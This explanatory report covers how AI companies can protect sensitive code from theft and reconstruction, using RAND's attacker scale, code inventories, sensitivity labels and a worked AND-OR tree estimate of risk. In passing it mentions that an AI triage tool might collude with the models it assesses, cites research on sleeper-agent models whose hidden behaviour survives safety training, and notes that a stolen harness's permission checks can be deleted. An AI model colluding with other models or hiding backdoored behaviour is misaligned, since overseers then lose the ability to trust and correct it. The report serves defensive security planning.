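# Protecting sensitive AI code from theft and reconstruction

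## What sensitive AI code is and how a system is put together from it

Sensitive AI code is non-public software whose disclosure would help an outsider build, run or extend a capable AI system. It includes the programs that train a model, the programs that run it after training, and the programs that let it act on a computer without a person typing each command. Developers write these as separate pieces, so a theft or a careless release can expose one piece while the rest stays private. Whoever gets that piece may attempt reconstruction, which means producing a working equivalent of the system from obtained fragments, public substitutes and newly written code. A fragment is a part of the system's code that does not do the system's job on its own.

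Little published work deals with reconstruction directly. The closest systematic treatment is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND of how to protect the techniques behind AI systems.

A harness is the program around a model that makes it an agent by giving it tools, memory and a repeating cycle of action. An outsider with a stolen harness and a downloaded public model may need little more than a change of settings to join the two, even without any training code. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, sends its requests to an address that the user can change, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that any server offering the same interface will work. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness as model-agnostic.

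So the outsider can probably get an agent that reads files, runs commands and works through long tasks, with the victim's tool designs and prompts built in. The outsider cannot get the victim's model this way, improve the public model by the victim's methods, or train a successor. A harness tuned to one model may also work less well with another; Codex, for example, has separate instructions for particular models.

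### The parts and what each contributes

Most parts of an autonomous AI system have some public counterpart. The examples in the table come largely from the appendix to the RAND study and from *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding harnesses.

| Part | What it contributes | Public counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers a model learns in training, which carry its abilities | Open-weight models |
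| Serving software | Loads the weights onto chips and turns requests into output at a tolerable cost | vLLM; published methods for attention and compression |
| Harness | Builds each request, runs the cycle, keeps the history | OpenHands, Aider, OpenCode |
| Tools and permissions | Let the model run commands, edit files and search, within rules | Tools and sandboxes in the open harnesses |
| Training code | Defines the model and spreads its training over many chips | The transformer design, the AdamW optimiser, ZeRO |
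| Post-training code | Turns a raw trained model into one that follows instructions and does particular jobs well | Published recipes for learning from human feedback |
| Data pipeline | Gathers, filters and deduplicates training text, or generates it | The Pile, C4 |
| Configuration | Holds the settings under which the other parts work together | Default settings of public projects |

A public counterpart may still be slower or worse than the private part it replaces. For example, a plain program can run a weight file, but good serving software manages the chips' memory so that many requests can share the chips, or has a small model draft text that the large one then checks. Without such methods, the same model is slower and costs more to run.

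Configuration may be the hardest part to guess, even though it looks like the least important. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an imaginary company whose prized secret is a training recipe, a specific combination of techniques and settings that reaches a given level of capability with substantially less computing power than competitors need. The combination could be secret even if every technique in it were public.

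### One cycle of an agent

Bolin explains step by step how the Codex agent handles a user's request, such as adding an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

The harness first assembles a prompt that includes the user's sentence, instructions for the model, definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and the current working directory. It sends the prompt to the model's server, where the serving software converts the text into tokens (integers that index the model's vocabulary), runs them through the weights, and converts the resulting tokens back into text. The reply may be a final answer or a proposed action. In Bolin's example, the action is a call to the shell tool with a command that prints the README.

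So far the model has only produced a description of a command, and nothing has happened on the user's computer. The harness applies its permission rules, asks the user for approval if the rules require it, runs the command inside a sandbox (a restricted area of the machine) and appends the output to the conversation. It then sends the conversation back to the model. The model's next reply can draw on the contents of the file, so it may propose an edit. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model replies to the user without another tool call.

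Without the harness and tools, a model can only produce text, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains for the company's own coding agent. *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a 2026 review, makes the point more generally. It attributes agency to the combination of a model and its surroundings, because a model alone has no structure that determines what it can reach or how it may act. If the weights are missing, the harness has nowhere to send its prompt. Training code is never part of the cycle, so the outsider with the stolen harness can manage without it.

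Someone who steals a harness's source code can delete most of the checks on what the agent may do, because those checks are largely harness code. But a harness can also depend on outside services, which the thief would have to replace. For example, a model can take in only so many tokens at once, and when a conversation nears that limit, Codex asks a special OpenAI endpoint for a shortened version, part of which comes back encrypted. An outsider using another company's model would need a replacement for that endpoint. The replacement could be simple, since an early version of Codex just asked the model for a summary, but the outsider would still have to notice that it was needed and write the code.

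### How much a stolen harness adds

Barbaste and colleagues give the best reason to think that the harness adds little. They divide a harness into seven subsystems: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety, coordination of several agents, and ways for users to extend it. The smallest harness they studied, mini-SWE-agent, reflects a design choice for each subsystem in about 100 lines of code, including the choice to have no coordination. Its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-repair tasks, fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The researchers acknowledge that these scores are self-reported and come from different models and dates. They interpret the larger systems as mostly adding safety, error recovery, cost control and room for extension.

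Controlled comparisons partly agree. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes tests of three models on long AI research tasks. Each model ran in Claude Code, in its own maker's harness (for Claude, also Claude Code) and in the open-source OpenCode. On best-of-three scores, no model moved by more than 0.035 between harnesses, and the ranking of the models never changed. In another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model held fixed, and 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness held fixed. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), which cites that result, warns that it rests mostly on single runs, without repeats to show how much scores vary by chance.

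Other figures are much larger. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, under a standardised harness and 55.4% under Claude Code. It also cites swings of nearly 48 points for a single model elsewhere. *What Does a Harness Buy?* mentions a comparison in which one model's scores spanned 27.4 points across five harnesses.

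Much of the conflict probably comes from which harnesses each comparison includes. A wide range of scores can mean that one harness was very bad, and a thief doesn't have to use that one. The relevant comparison is between the stolen harness and the best free one. *Beyond Final Scores* found almost no difference there, while the SWE-bench Pro result suggests that a gap of several points is possible. For coding agents, then, the choice of model will usually matter more than the theft of a harness. This may not hold for a private harness built for a task that has no good public one.

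Barbaste and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which software automatically revised a harness that initially offered only a command line. The improvements carried over to other families of models. They came from tools, long-term memory and the code between model and tools; the written instructions to the model did not produce them on their own. If that result holds generally, someone stealing part of a harness would gain more from the tool code than from the prompt.

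### Code, weights and insights

Code and weights are distinct from each other and from what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, which are techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems, whether they are in code, in documents or in people's heads. An insight may fill a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines, or it may be tiny. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on protecting AI laboratories from states, contrasts weights, which are massive matrices kept mostly in data centres, with secrets that can be "just a couple lines of code". Plenty of code contains no insight, such as the part of a harness that draws its menus.

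Someone who steals a weight file can immediately run and fine-tune that one model without doing any research. A stolen insight can't be run, but it can improve every model its holder trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between its answers. They argue that a thief who stole this method before it was published would have had no model to deploy, but would have had an advantage in every later generation of models.

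That advantage depends on having computing power, data and skilled engineers. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run of one model, excluding earlier research and experiments, and analysts cited in the RAND study put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. An outsider without such means can sell a stolen training recipe more easily than use it. The recipe also loses value over time. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, so rivals may find the same trick, or a better one, fairly soon.

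The need for resources is much weaker outside training, which matters directly for the outsider with the harness. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are particularly concerned about techniques for post-training and for running models, including harness techniques, because small teams can apply them to public models with few resources. By their definition, weights are never insights, although studying a weight file may reveal something about the methods that produced it.

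### Where code sits, and two ways to attack it

Six terms from ordinary software engineering recur in any account of how code escapes.

- A **repository** is the store in which a team keeps a project's code and the history of its changes. A full copy usually brings the history along, including files that somebody later deleted.
- A **dependency** is outside code that a project needs in order to work. Most dependencies have dependencies of their own.
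- A **package registry** is a service from which developers' tools download dependencies by name, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python.
- An **access token** is a string of characters that lets a program into a service without a password. Anyone who copies the string gets the same access until it expires or its owner cancels it.
- A **build pipeline** is the automated sequence that fetches dependencies, tests the code and packages it for release. It must read the source to do this, and it often holds tokens too.
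- A **source map** is a file that links the compressed code in a released program to the original source, so that developers can trace errors. A map that ships by mistake can give every customer the source.

Storing tokens in repositories is risky. An earlier RAND study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), reported that 5.5 of every 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub contained unprotected secrets.

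Security specialists distinguish confidentiality, which means that nobody reads the code without authorisation, from integrity, which means that nobody changes it without authorisation. Either can be breached without the other. OpenAI publishes the source of Codex CLI, so its confidentiality is not at stake, but a hidden change to it could harm everyone who runs it. A thief who copies a private repository breaches its confidentiality but may leave the original unchanged. *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues that integrity receives too little attention given its importance to national security, while confidentiality receives at least some.

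Some measures mainly protect confidentiality and others integrity, though they overlap a good deal. Encryption, lists of authorised readers and monitoring for bulk copying protect confidentiality. Review of changes, provenance (a verifiable record of where code came from, who changed it and how it was built) and attestation (a signed statement about a piece of software, such as which build service produced it) protect integrity. Strong login checks and dependency audits protect both, since a malicious dependency inside a build pipeline can copy the source as well as alter it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deal with integrity only where it affects confidentiality, so their framework needs to be supplemented on tampering.

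### RAND's method and its scale of attackers

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their study in July 2026, but its main evidence comes from a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten in writing, and the team interviewed eight experts at greater length. The participants judged which attacks were feasible for which attackers and which defences would stop them. The team compared the two sets of ratings, looked for places where the defences fell short, and adjusted its proposed levels of protection accordingly.

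The resulting catalogue lists 44 attack vectors, or distinct techniques for obtaining an insight. They fall into nine categories, including stolen credentials, bribery, break-ins and supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach their target through software, tools or vendors the target trusts). The 2024 study of weights supplied 38 of the vectors. Most of the six new ones arise because people can say an insight aloud or see it on a screen.

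These ratings are the judgements of a small group of experts that leaned towards security engineers and managers. Only one participant had expertise in AI research and only one in supply-chain attacks, which the study nonetheless rates as a near-universal threat. The ratings are a reasonable guide to which routes deserve attention, but a weak basis for fine distinctions between them.

The study classifies possible attackers using the 2024 report's scale of operational capacity (OC). Each level describes a single operation, and the budgets are upper limits.

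| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker working opportunistically |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicate, or an insider |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | One year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored group |
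| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public methods | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operation of a leading state |

Insiders rank as OC3 because they start with access, even though they have far less money and skill than a syndicate. RAND matches each OC level to one of five cumulative insight security levels (ISLs). ISL3, for instance, describes the measures likely to stop an OC3 attacker.

The outsider with the stolen harness could be at OC1, the lowest level of this scale. The experts judged several routes feasible even for OC1, including exposed credentials, badly configured systems and compromised software dependencies, because these rely on the defender's mistakes.

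The scale also measures attackers in human labour, and AI is changing how much that labour can achieve. The RAND study cites market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the vendor, so even the cheapest would use up an entire OC2 budget. But in the same month as the workshop, Thiergart told her audience that somebody had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find one in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. If such help is cheap, a lone attacker can do more than the OC1 and OC2 rows suggest, and ratings from May 2025 will understate the threat from people with small budgets.

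## Listing the pieces and deciding which to protect

A company can keep its model weights on a few servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that RAND's 2024 study of weights requires this from its second security level upwards and bans copies on laptops. Sensitive code can't be confined like this because people have to read, edit and discuss it, which leaves copies. An inventory therefore has to cover the copies as well as the originals.

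### Taking the inventory

Suppose an engineer finds a better way to adjust the size of a model's learning steps during training. She tests it on her laptop in a notebook, a document that mixes code with results and notes. She adds ten lines to the training repository and three settings to a configuration file, and the build pipeline caches its intermediate files. She pastes the ten lines into a chat channel for a colleague to check and puts a graph on a slide. A contractor who maintains the computing cluster has a clone of the repository, and the company's AI coding assistant has indexed it. The idea now exists in eight places, and a list of repositories would include perhaps two of them.

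Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat such stray copies as a separate attack route because companies rarely guard them as well as the main copy. Besides notebooks and chat logs, they list email attachments, shared documents, experimental branches, abandoned repositories, and drafts of papers and grant applications. Poorly guarded copies of data contributed to breaches at Uber, Heathrow Airport and the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Failed experiments belong in the inventory too, since a rival who knows what failed can avoid repeating it.

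Most of the search for copies of the code is ordinary IT work. The code-hosting service can list every repository, including archived ones and personal copies. Device-management software can show which laptops hold clones. Searching chat and shared documents for distinctive function names turns up pasted code, and payment records show which vendors to ask about copies. Build caches are easier to miss because few people think of temporary files as source code. For each item, the company should record what the code does, who owns it, where the copies are and who can read them.

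Intruders have reportedly exploited both chat systems and vendor access at AI companies. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on models that companies use internally, notes that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release.

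The coding assistant's index is the newest kind of copy. To answer questions about a large codebase, an assistant typically cuts the code into short passages and stores them in a searchable form, often as embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning). An assistant that can search every repository can show users code they don't have permission to open. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that this can happen by accident as well as through an attack. The inventory should therefore list the index separately and count everyone who can query it as a possible reader of everything in it. RAND's fourth level bans assistants that run outside the company's own systems, but an internal index still needs its own entry.

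A large company will have too many items to examine one by one. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends automatic triage for internal models and suggests extending the inventory to training data and proprietary algorithms. The triage considers what a model can do, which internal systems it can reach, and what would happen if somebody stole it or tampered with it. The same criteria work for code, counting any access tokens stored beside it as part of its reach. The essay also warns that an AI used for sorting might collude with the models it assesses. A tool that sorts code also has to read all of it, so the tool becomes another system to protect.

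### Six properties for ranking an item

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe algorithmic insights by six properties, which also work for code. The first four affect how easily an item escapes:

- **Size** is how much information a thief must carry away, and how intricate it is.
- **Access** is the number of people who need the item for their work.
- **Medium** is where the item exists, such as in code, on slides or in somebody's memory.
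- **Observability** is how much outsiders can infer from a product's behaviour, without stealing anything.

The other two affect what the item is worth to a thief. **Transferability** is how well it works with other models, chips or tasks. **Shelf life** is how long it stays useful before better methods replace it or somebody else discovers it.

The RAND team does not score particular items, so the judgements below are illustrative.

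| Property | Ten-line training trick | Large training pipeline | Agent harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Fits in one message or in memory | Tens of thousands of lines | From about 100 lines to a very large program |
| Access | Few need to understand it, but everyone with the training code can read it | Researchers, infrastructure and operations staff | Product engineers, and customers if it runs on their machines |
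| Medium | Code, chat, slides, memory | Repositories, configuration, build systems, documents | Repositories and the released program |
| Observability | Often none | Low, though a model's speed and output give hints about its design | High, since users can watch many of its actions |
| Transferability | High if it works across models | Limited where it depends on the company's own cluster | High, with some tuning for each model |
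| Shelf life | Weeks or years, depending on rediscovery | Varies from part to part | Probably short for general coding, longer for unusual private tasks |

The trick may be the hardest of these to protect because a thief can memorise it without copying any files, and the company may never learn of the loss. The pipeline is harder to steal, since a thief must move a large set of files, which monitoring for bulk copying may catch, and then adapt the code to different hardware.

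Small items can also be among the most valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most large language models. Workshop participants said an idea like this could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

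The company can still reduce the number of people who know the trick. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner claimed that thousands of people across the leading AI laboratories had access to the most important secrets, though probably only dozens at a given laboratory needed the implementation details of a given breakthrough. He also pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though people had told him that an hour's conversation could destroy such a firm's advantage. This evidence is second-hand, and trading firms may not face the same attackers, but it suggests that small secrets can be protected.

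It is more practical to set an item's level by the harm its disclosure would do, and then use size, access and medium to choose the protections, than to combine all six properties into a single score. High observability, for example, is hard to score because it makes an item easier to lose but also makes secrecy less worthwhile, since outsiders can work the item out anyway. ANSSI's *Sensitive Data and Processing* (2025), guidance from the French cybersecurity agency, recommends a single scale of impact for the whole organisation. Level 1 covers data whose compromise would have only minor effects, levels 2 and 3 cover significant and serious effects, and level 4 covers effects that are likely to be critical.

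On that scale, a trick that saves a large share of training costs might be level 4, the pipeline around it level 3, and most of a coding harness level 1 or 2. A copy of the trick in a chat message should have the same level as the copy in the repository.

### From levels to rules about people

A level is useful only if it changes who may read the item and under what conditions. The most detailed recent scheme for AI companies comes from the SL5 Task Force, named after the highest of RAND's security levels. The task force wants these companies to be able to withstand the top-priority operations of leading states. The Institute for Security and Technology says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that the group includes decision-makers from AI laboratories, chip suppliers, data-centre operators and government representatives.

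*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, which apply to jobs rather than to code. The company assigns each position a level based on its access to the most capable models and to security-critical infrastructure. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers the custodians of model weights.

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
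|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Disclosure form; new screening every 18 months | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Heavier | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form plus interviews with the person and referees | Heavier still | Also to follow two-person approval and give notice of travel |
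| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4; new screening every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of work on compartmented systems | Also to follow custodian rules and accept restrictions after leaving |

An engineer who moves to a higher-level job must pass a new screening. The company reviews the level of each position every year, and it can suspend access if monitoring reveals signs of risk. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the rooms with protected systems without an escort, so a SenL-4 engineer needs one just as a visiting vendor does. Two authorised people must be in these rooms at all times. Operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian.

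This scheme fits weights better than code. The assets Thiergart and colleagues want to protect include research and software that could help a rival build comparable models. But by their summary of the levels, a researcher who knows the ten-line trick could hold a fairly low level if they never touch weights or critical infrastructure. The standard is a first draft (version 0.1) and leaves the full definitions to a separate framework document.

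A company can fill the gap by labelling the code as well. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Data Security Levels* describes a similar scheme, in which each piece of data has a label from DSL-0 to DSL-5+ that determines how people store and share it. An AI company could combine the two approaches by making SenL-4 the minimum for any job that requires reading level 4 code. The code's label would then determine who needs interviews, who appears on the list of authorised readers and whose reading the company logs.

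It is unclear how much the vetting would achieve. The disclosure form is modelled on the US government's form for security clearances, but a private company can check only sources that it may lawfully consult. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this is enough against a nation-state, and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois allow the monitoring. Companies may get government help with vetting. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 told defence, energy and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed such help as one thing the partnerships could include.

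### Secrecy or publication

Deciding what to label also means deciding what to keep secret, and people disagree about that for reasons beyond security. In 2024 Aschenbrenner argued that laboratories had to protect their methods immediately, years before they needed comparable protection for weights. He reasoned that a stolen copy of GPT-4 would soon be out of date, while laboratories were already developing the methods for much more powerful systems. He estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved roughly threefold a year and concluded that a lead of several years could be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He predicted that without better security, key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

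That period has passed, but outsiders can't easily check the prediction, since the theft of an idea may leave no trace. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's competitive results at least partly to algorithmic innovations. If rivals can find good methods for themselves, secrecy delays them less than Aschenbrenner expected.

When physicists realised in 1939 that nuclear fission might make a bomb possible, Leo Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to withhold results from Nazi Germany, but Niels Bohr insisted that physics must never become secret. Szilard's side eventually prevailed, and *Situational Awareness* treats the episode as a precedent for AI.

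People can defend publication without going as far as Bohr. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made models more useful and brought their behaviour closer to what people wanted. Keeping it secret would have denied rivals both a commercial advantage and a safety method. Publication also lets outsiders find faults. Anthropic's published research on "sleeper agents" showed that standard safety training can fail to remove hidden behaviour from a model, and the RAND team drew on it when listing ways attackers might steal insights. Published techniques for improving medical reasoning could also help many people the original developer would never serve.

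Advocates of secrecy can answer that a company can share safety findings without publishing everything, and can show sensitive methods to selected outside reviewers. Aschenbrenner adds that a country with a lead of one or two years has time to slow down and make a dangerous system safe, whereas a lead of one or two months would leave no time for caution. He answers the complaint that security slows research by saying that it is better to work at 90% of the pace and keep the results as a national advantage than to have everything stolen and keep none.

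The comparison is too simple. Secrecy never works completely, and a country whose methods leak still has its engineers, chips and data. Defenders of openness can also reply that a lead helps safety only if the leader uses it for safety work, which outsiders can't verify when the work is secret. Selected reviewers would help verify this, but the company would probably choose them. American laboratories that hide a method from China usually hide it from each other too, so each has to repeat the others' work.

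Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no side and call the question highly contested. They say the decision should depend partly on whether a method enables harmful capabilities and on how likely others are to discover it independently.

Much of the dispute can probably be settled item by item. Because a company can't take back a publication, it has good reason to start with a restrictive label on a new, powerful method and set a date for reviewing it. It has little reason to hide ordinary harness code that has good public equivalents. The case for secrecy is strongest for compact methods that work across many models and that nobody else is about to find, although these are also the hardest to keep secret.

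### How labelling fails

The easiest mistake is to mark everything secret, since employees are unlikely to get into trouble for choosing too high a level. If the code that draws a harness's menus has the same label as the ten-line trick, the engineer who maintains the menus needs the same vetting as the trick's inventor. The company then has to pay for hundreds of unnecessary interviews or give almost everyone the highest access, which defeats the purpose of the label. Staff also can't tell from the label which code needs the most care. Requiring a written reason for each top-level label would help, as would the review dates.

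A correct label can also have no effect. The RAND team's list of attack routes includes security policies that a company adopts but never puts into practice. The team reports that more than 11% of reported US data breaches involved accidental disclosure by the organisation itself. AI tools make the problem worse. NHIMG, a trade publisher on the security of machine identities, warns that controls tend to fail when a document's classification exists only in its metadata and an AI system takes in the plain text or shared embeddings. An assistant could then summarise a level 4 file for somebody with level 1 access. RAND's third level calls for technical enforcement through tags on the files themselves.

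File tags can't control what researchers say in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that researchers may not know which technical details are protected and which they may publish, especially when a friendly stranger at a conference seems to be just discussing work. A label should therefore identify the sensitive idea, because "Confidential" at the top of a 3,000-line file gives readers very little information about what to protect.

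Finally, a collection of files can need a higher label than any single file in it. A list of training settings may reveal little without the code it applies to, and a description of the data mixture or a log of failed experiments may seem just as unimportant. But someone who obtains all three and fills the gaps with public training code may have most of the training recipe.

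## Estimating whether separate pieces add up to a working system

A thief who has a list of training settings, a description of the data mixture and a log of failed experiments has three documents and no AI system. How much the theft matters depends on what else the thief can steal, download or write. The fear that the pieces will add up to a system rests on four premises:

1. The parts of the system are separable, so someone can hold or replace one without the others.
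2. An outsider can obtain, replace or rewrite enough of the parts.
3. The outsider can make those parts work together.
4. The outsider has the computing power and skill to do all this.

If all four premises are true, the outsider can produce a working equivalent of the system. Whether they are true depends on what the outsider wants to build. An agent that writes ordinary software needs little more than a public model and a public harness, so nobody has to steal anything to build one. An agent as capable as a leading company's own is much harder to build. Secrecy is supposed to protect this second kind of agent, so it is the right target for testing the premises.

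### Testing the premises

Separability is the easiest premise to accept, because software engineers deliberately design for it. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) explains that engineers divide a complex system into modules with carefully defined features, so that a team can develop and test each module without the rest. If the separation is strict, people can reuse or change one module without knowing the others. The paper argues for specialised AI systems over general ones and doesn't discuss theft, but a thief could also easily reuse a module that was designed for other teams to reuse. The paper also recommends having several interchangeable versions of each module, so that the system survives if one fails. An outsider who is missing a module may therefore find a ready replacement.

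Some parts of an AI system are harder to separate than others. For example, a training pipeline written for one company's cluster mixes the method with the details of the hardware. Companies also have commercial reasons to join parts together. El-Mhamdi and colleagues mention Google and Apple, whose hardware, operating systems and applications make each other more valuable. An AI company that designs its code around its own chips probably gets some protection as a side effect.

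The second premise is more plausible for some parts than for others. A thief can get a training recipe by copying the code, taking a document or getting a developer to talk, and only one of these has to work. Public projects supply rough equivalents of most other parts. An outsider may also be able to rewrite a missing module, since the surrounding code shows its inputs and expected outputs.

Nobody can rewrite model weights this way, because they result from a long computation on a large body of data and can't be read off the training code. An outsider without the weights has to steal them, train a new model or settle for a public one. Most outsiders can't afford to train a leading model, and settling for a public one means giving up the harder target. For them, the second premise fails without the weights, however much code they steal. The objection is much weaker against a rival company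 or a state that already trains large models.

The third premise is uncertain because parts that worked together inside the company may have interfaces that don't match those of substitutes. Some mismatches are easy to fix because the program stops with an error message, and an engineer can correct the format or version that caused it. Mismatches are harder to fix when everything runs but the results are poor. Nobody can fully specify what a harness needs from its model. El-Mhamdi and colleagues explain that modern programming languages let engineers specify what inputs a module accepts and catch many errors before the program runs, but that learned systems don't lend themselves to such specifications.

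Hypertelia, a term borrowed from biology, describes technical objects so closely adapted to one environment that they work badly elsewhere. A private harness tuned to a private model could work badly with another model for this reason, but an outsider can test the harness in minutes and adjust it. A mistake in a training run may show up only after weeks of expensive computation, so mismatches protect training code much better than harness code.

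One objection to the fourth premise, which concerns the builder, is that much of what engineers know is tacit, meaning that they can use it but can't fully explain it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi, "we can know more than we can tell", and report that studies of work repeatedly find people doing more than their formal instructions describe. An engineer may recognise from the shape of a graph that a training run is about to fail, although the code contains no rule for this.

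A lack of tacit knowledge is a serious obstacle for a newcomer but a smaller one for a rival laboratory, whose engineers have learned similar lessons themselves. It tends to delay builders more than it stops them, since they can replace some of the missing knowledge through trial and error, though this takes time and computing power. A stolen repository can also contain part of that knowledge in its comments, abandoned branches and change history.

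Computing power is a firmer limit, but a thief who lacks it can still sell the recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the thief can also use the recipe to close one specific gap without copying the whole system. The company should therefore judge this premise by the resources of the best-equipped likely recipient.

The computing power an outsider needs also changes. Because algorithms improve, matching a fixed level of performance takes only about a third as much after a year. But the RAND team reports that the computing power leading developers use for training has grown about fivefold a year, so an outsider who wants to keep up with them needs more every year, even after stealing their methods.

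The reconstruction argument holds for some outsiders and targets but not for others. A company comparing defences needs a rough estimate of how likely each case is.

### The AND-OR tree

An AND-OR tree starts with the outsider's goal and divides it into the things the goal requires. The outsider needs every branch under an AND node to succeed, but only one under an OR node. Each branch eventually ends in a leaf, and the company assigns each leaf a probability. Safety engineers use similar diagrams, called fault trees, to estimate how failures of single components could combine into an accident.

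The simplest formulas assume that the branches are independent, which means that success on one branch makes success on another neither more nor less likely. For branches with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

- AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The OR formula multiplies the chances of failure to get the chance that every branch fails, then subtracts the result from 1.

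The following invented example illustrates the method, and its numbers are not estimates for any real company. The goal is for an outsider to have a working equivalent of a company's private agent within one year.

- System (AND)
  - Model (OR)
    - The outsider steals the weights: 0.02
    - The outsider trains an equivalent model (AND)
      - Obtains the training recipe: 0.10
      - Obtains the training code: 0.10
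      - Has enough computing power: 0.5
  - Serving software, which is public: 1
  - Harness (OR)
    - The private harness leaks: 0.10
    - A public substitute is good enough: 0.80

The calculation runs from the leaves upwards:

- Harness: 1 − (0.90 × 0.20) = 0.82
- Training an equivalent model: 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.005
- Model, by either route: 1 − (0.98 × 0.995) = 0.0249
- System: 0.0249 × 1 × 0.82 = 0.0204, or about 2.0%

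Suppose the company makes its harness perfectly secret, so that the chance of a leak falls from 0.10 to zero. The outsider can still use a public harness, so the harness node falls only from 0.82 to 0.80. The total risk falls only from 2.04% to 1.99%, however much the company spends on keeping the harness secret.

If the harness had no usable public counterpart, its node would equal the chance of a leak, 0.10, and the total would be about 0.25%. Perfect secrecy would then bring the total to zero. The value of keeping a part secret depends heavily on how good the public alternative is, which the company can check by testing that alternative.

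The example leaves out the third premise, that the parts work together. The company can add it as another requirement at the top AND node. If the chance of successful integration is 0.5, given that the outsider has all the parts, the total falls to about 1.0%. A separate integration leaf on each route to the model would be more accurate, because running stolen weights requires less adjustment than repeating somebody else's training run.

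The example also leaves out at least one way to get a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list model extraction as an attack, in which the attacker sends a model enough questions to build an imitation from its answers. If extraction had a 0.03 chance of producing a good enough copy, the total would rise from 2.0% to 4.4%. In general, forgetting a branch of an OR node makes the estimate too low, and forgetting a requirement at an AND node makes it too high.

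It may also be worth splitting a single leaf into branches. The recipe's 0.10 could combine three routes, with a 0.04 chance of copied code, 0.03 of a stolen document and 0.03 of a developer disclosing it. The OR formula gives 0.097 for these, or about 0.10. Completely securing the code would still leave a chance of about 0.06 that the recipe leaks through the other two routes.

### Why independence is the weakest assumption

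Multiplying 0.10 by 0.10 makes sense only if stealing the recipe doesn't make it easier to steal the training code. But one researcher's account may well give access to both. If a thief who gets one always gets the other, the chance of having both is 0.10, ten times the 0.01 originally calculated. With the leaf estimates unchanged, the training route rises from 0.005 to 0.05, the model node rises to 0.069, and the total becomes about 5.7%.

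The chance of meeting two requirements is the chance of meeting the first multiplied by the chance of meeting the second given that the first has been met. In the original example, the second number is 0.10. With the shared account, it is 1. If half of the thieves who get the recipe also get the code, it is 0.5, and the chance of getting both is about 3.6%.

Engineers call this problem common-cause failure. Two backup pumps offer less protection than they seem to if both depend on the same power supply.

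There are good reasons to expect common causes in the theft of AI code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that attackers usually chain several techniques in one campaign, so an intruder who has succeeded once may be well placed to take the next item. Attackers also choose their targets, and someone who steals a training recipe probably has the computing power to use it or knows a buyer who does. If the attacker is certain to have computing power and one account gives access to both the recipe and the code, the total in the example rises to 9.7%.

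Connections between branches can also make the risk lower than the OR formula gives. If one break-in exposes both the recipe and the weights, the two routes to a model overlap, and the formula counts some of the danger twice. Weights can also reveal something about how a company trained them. That would matter if the goal were to train a successor, but it doesn't affect this example, because an outsider with the weights already has the model.

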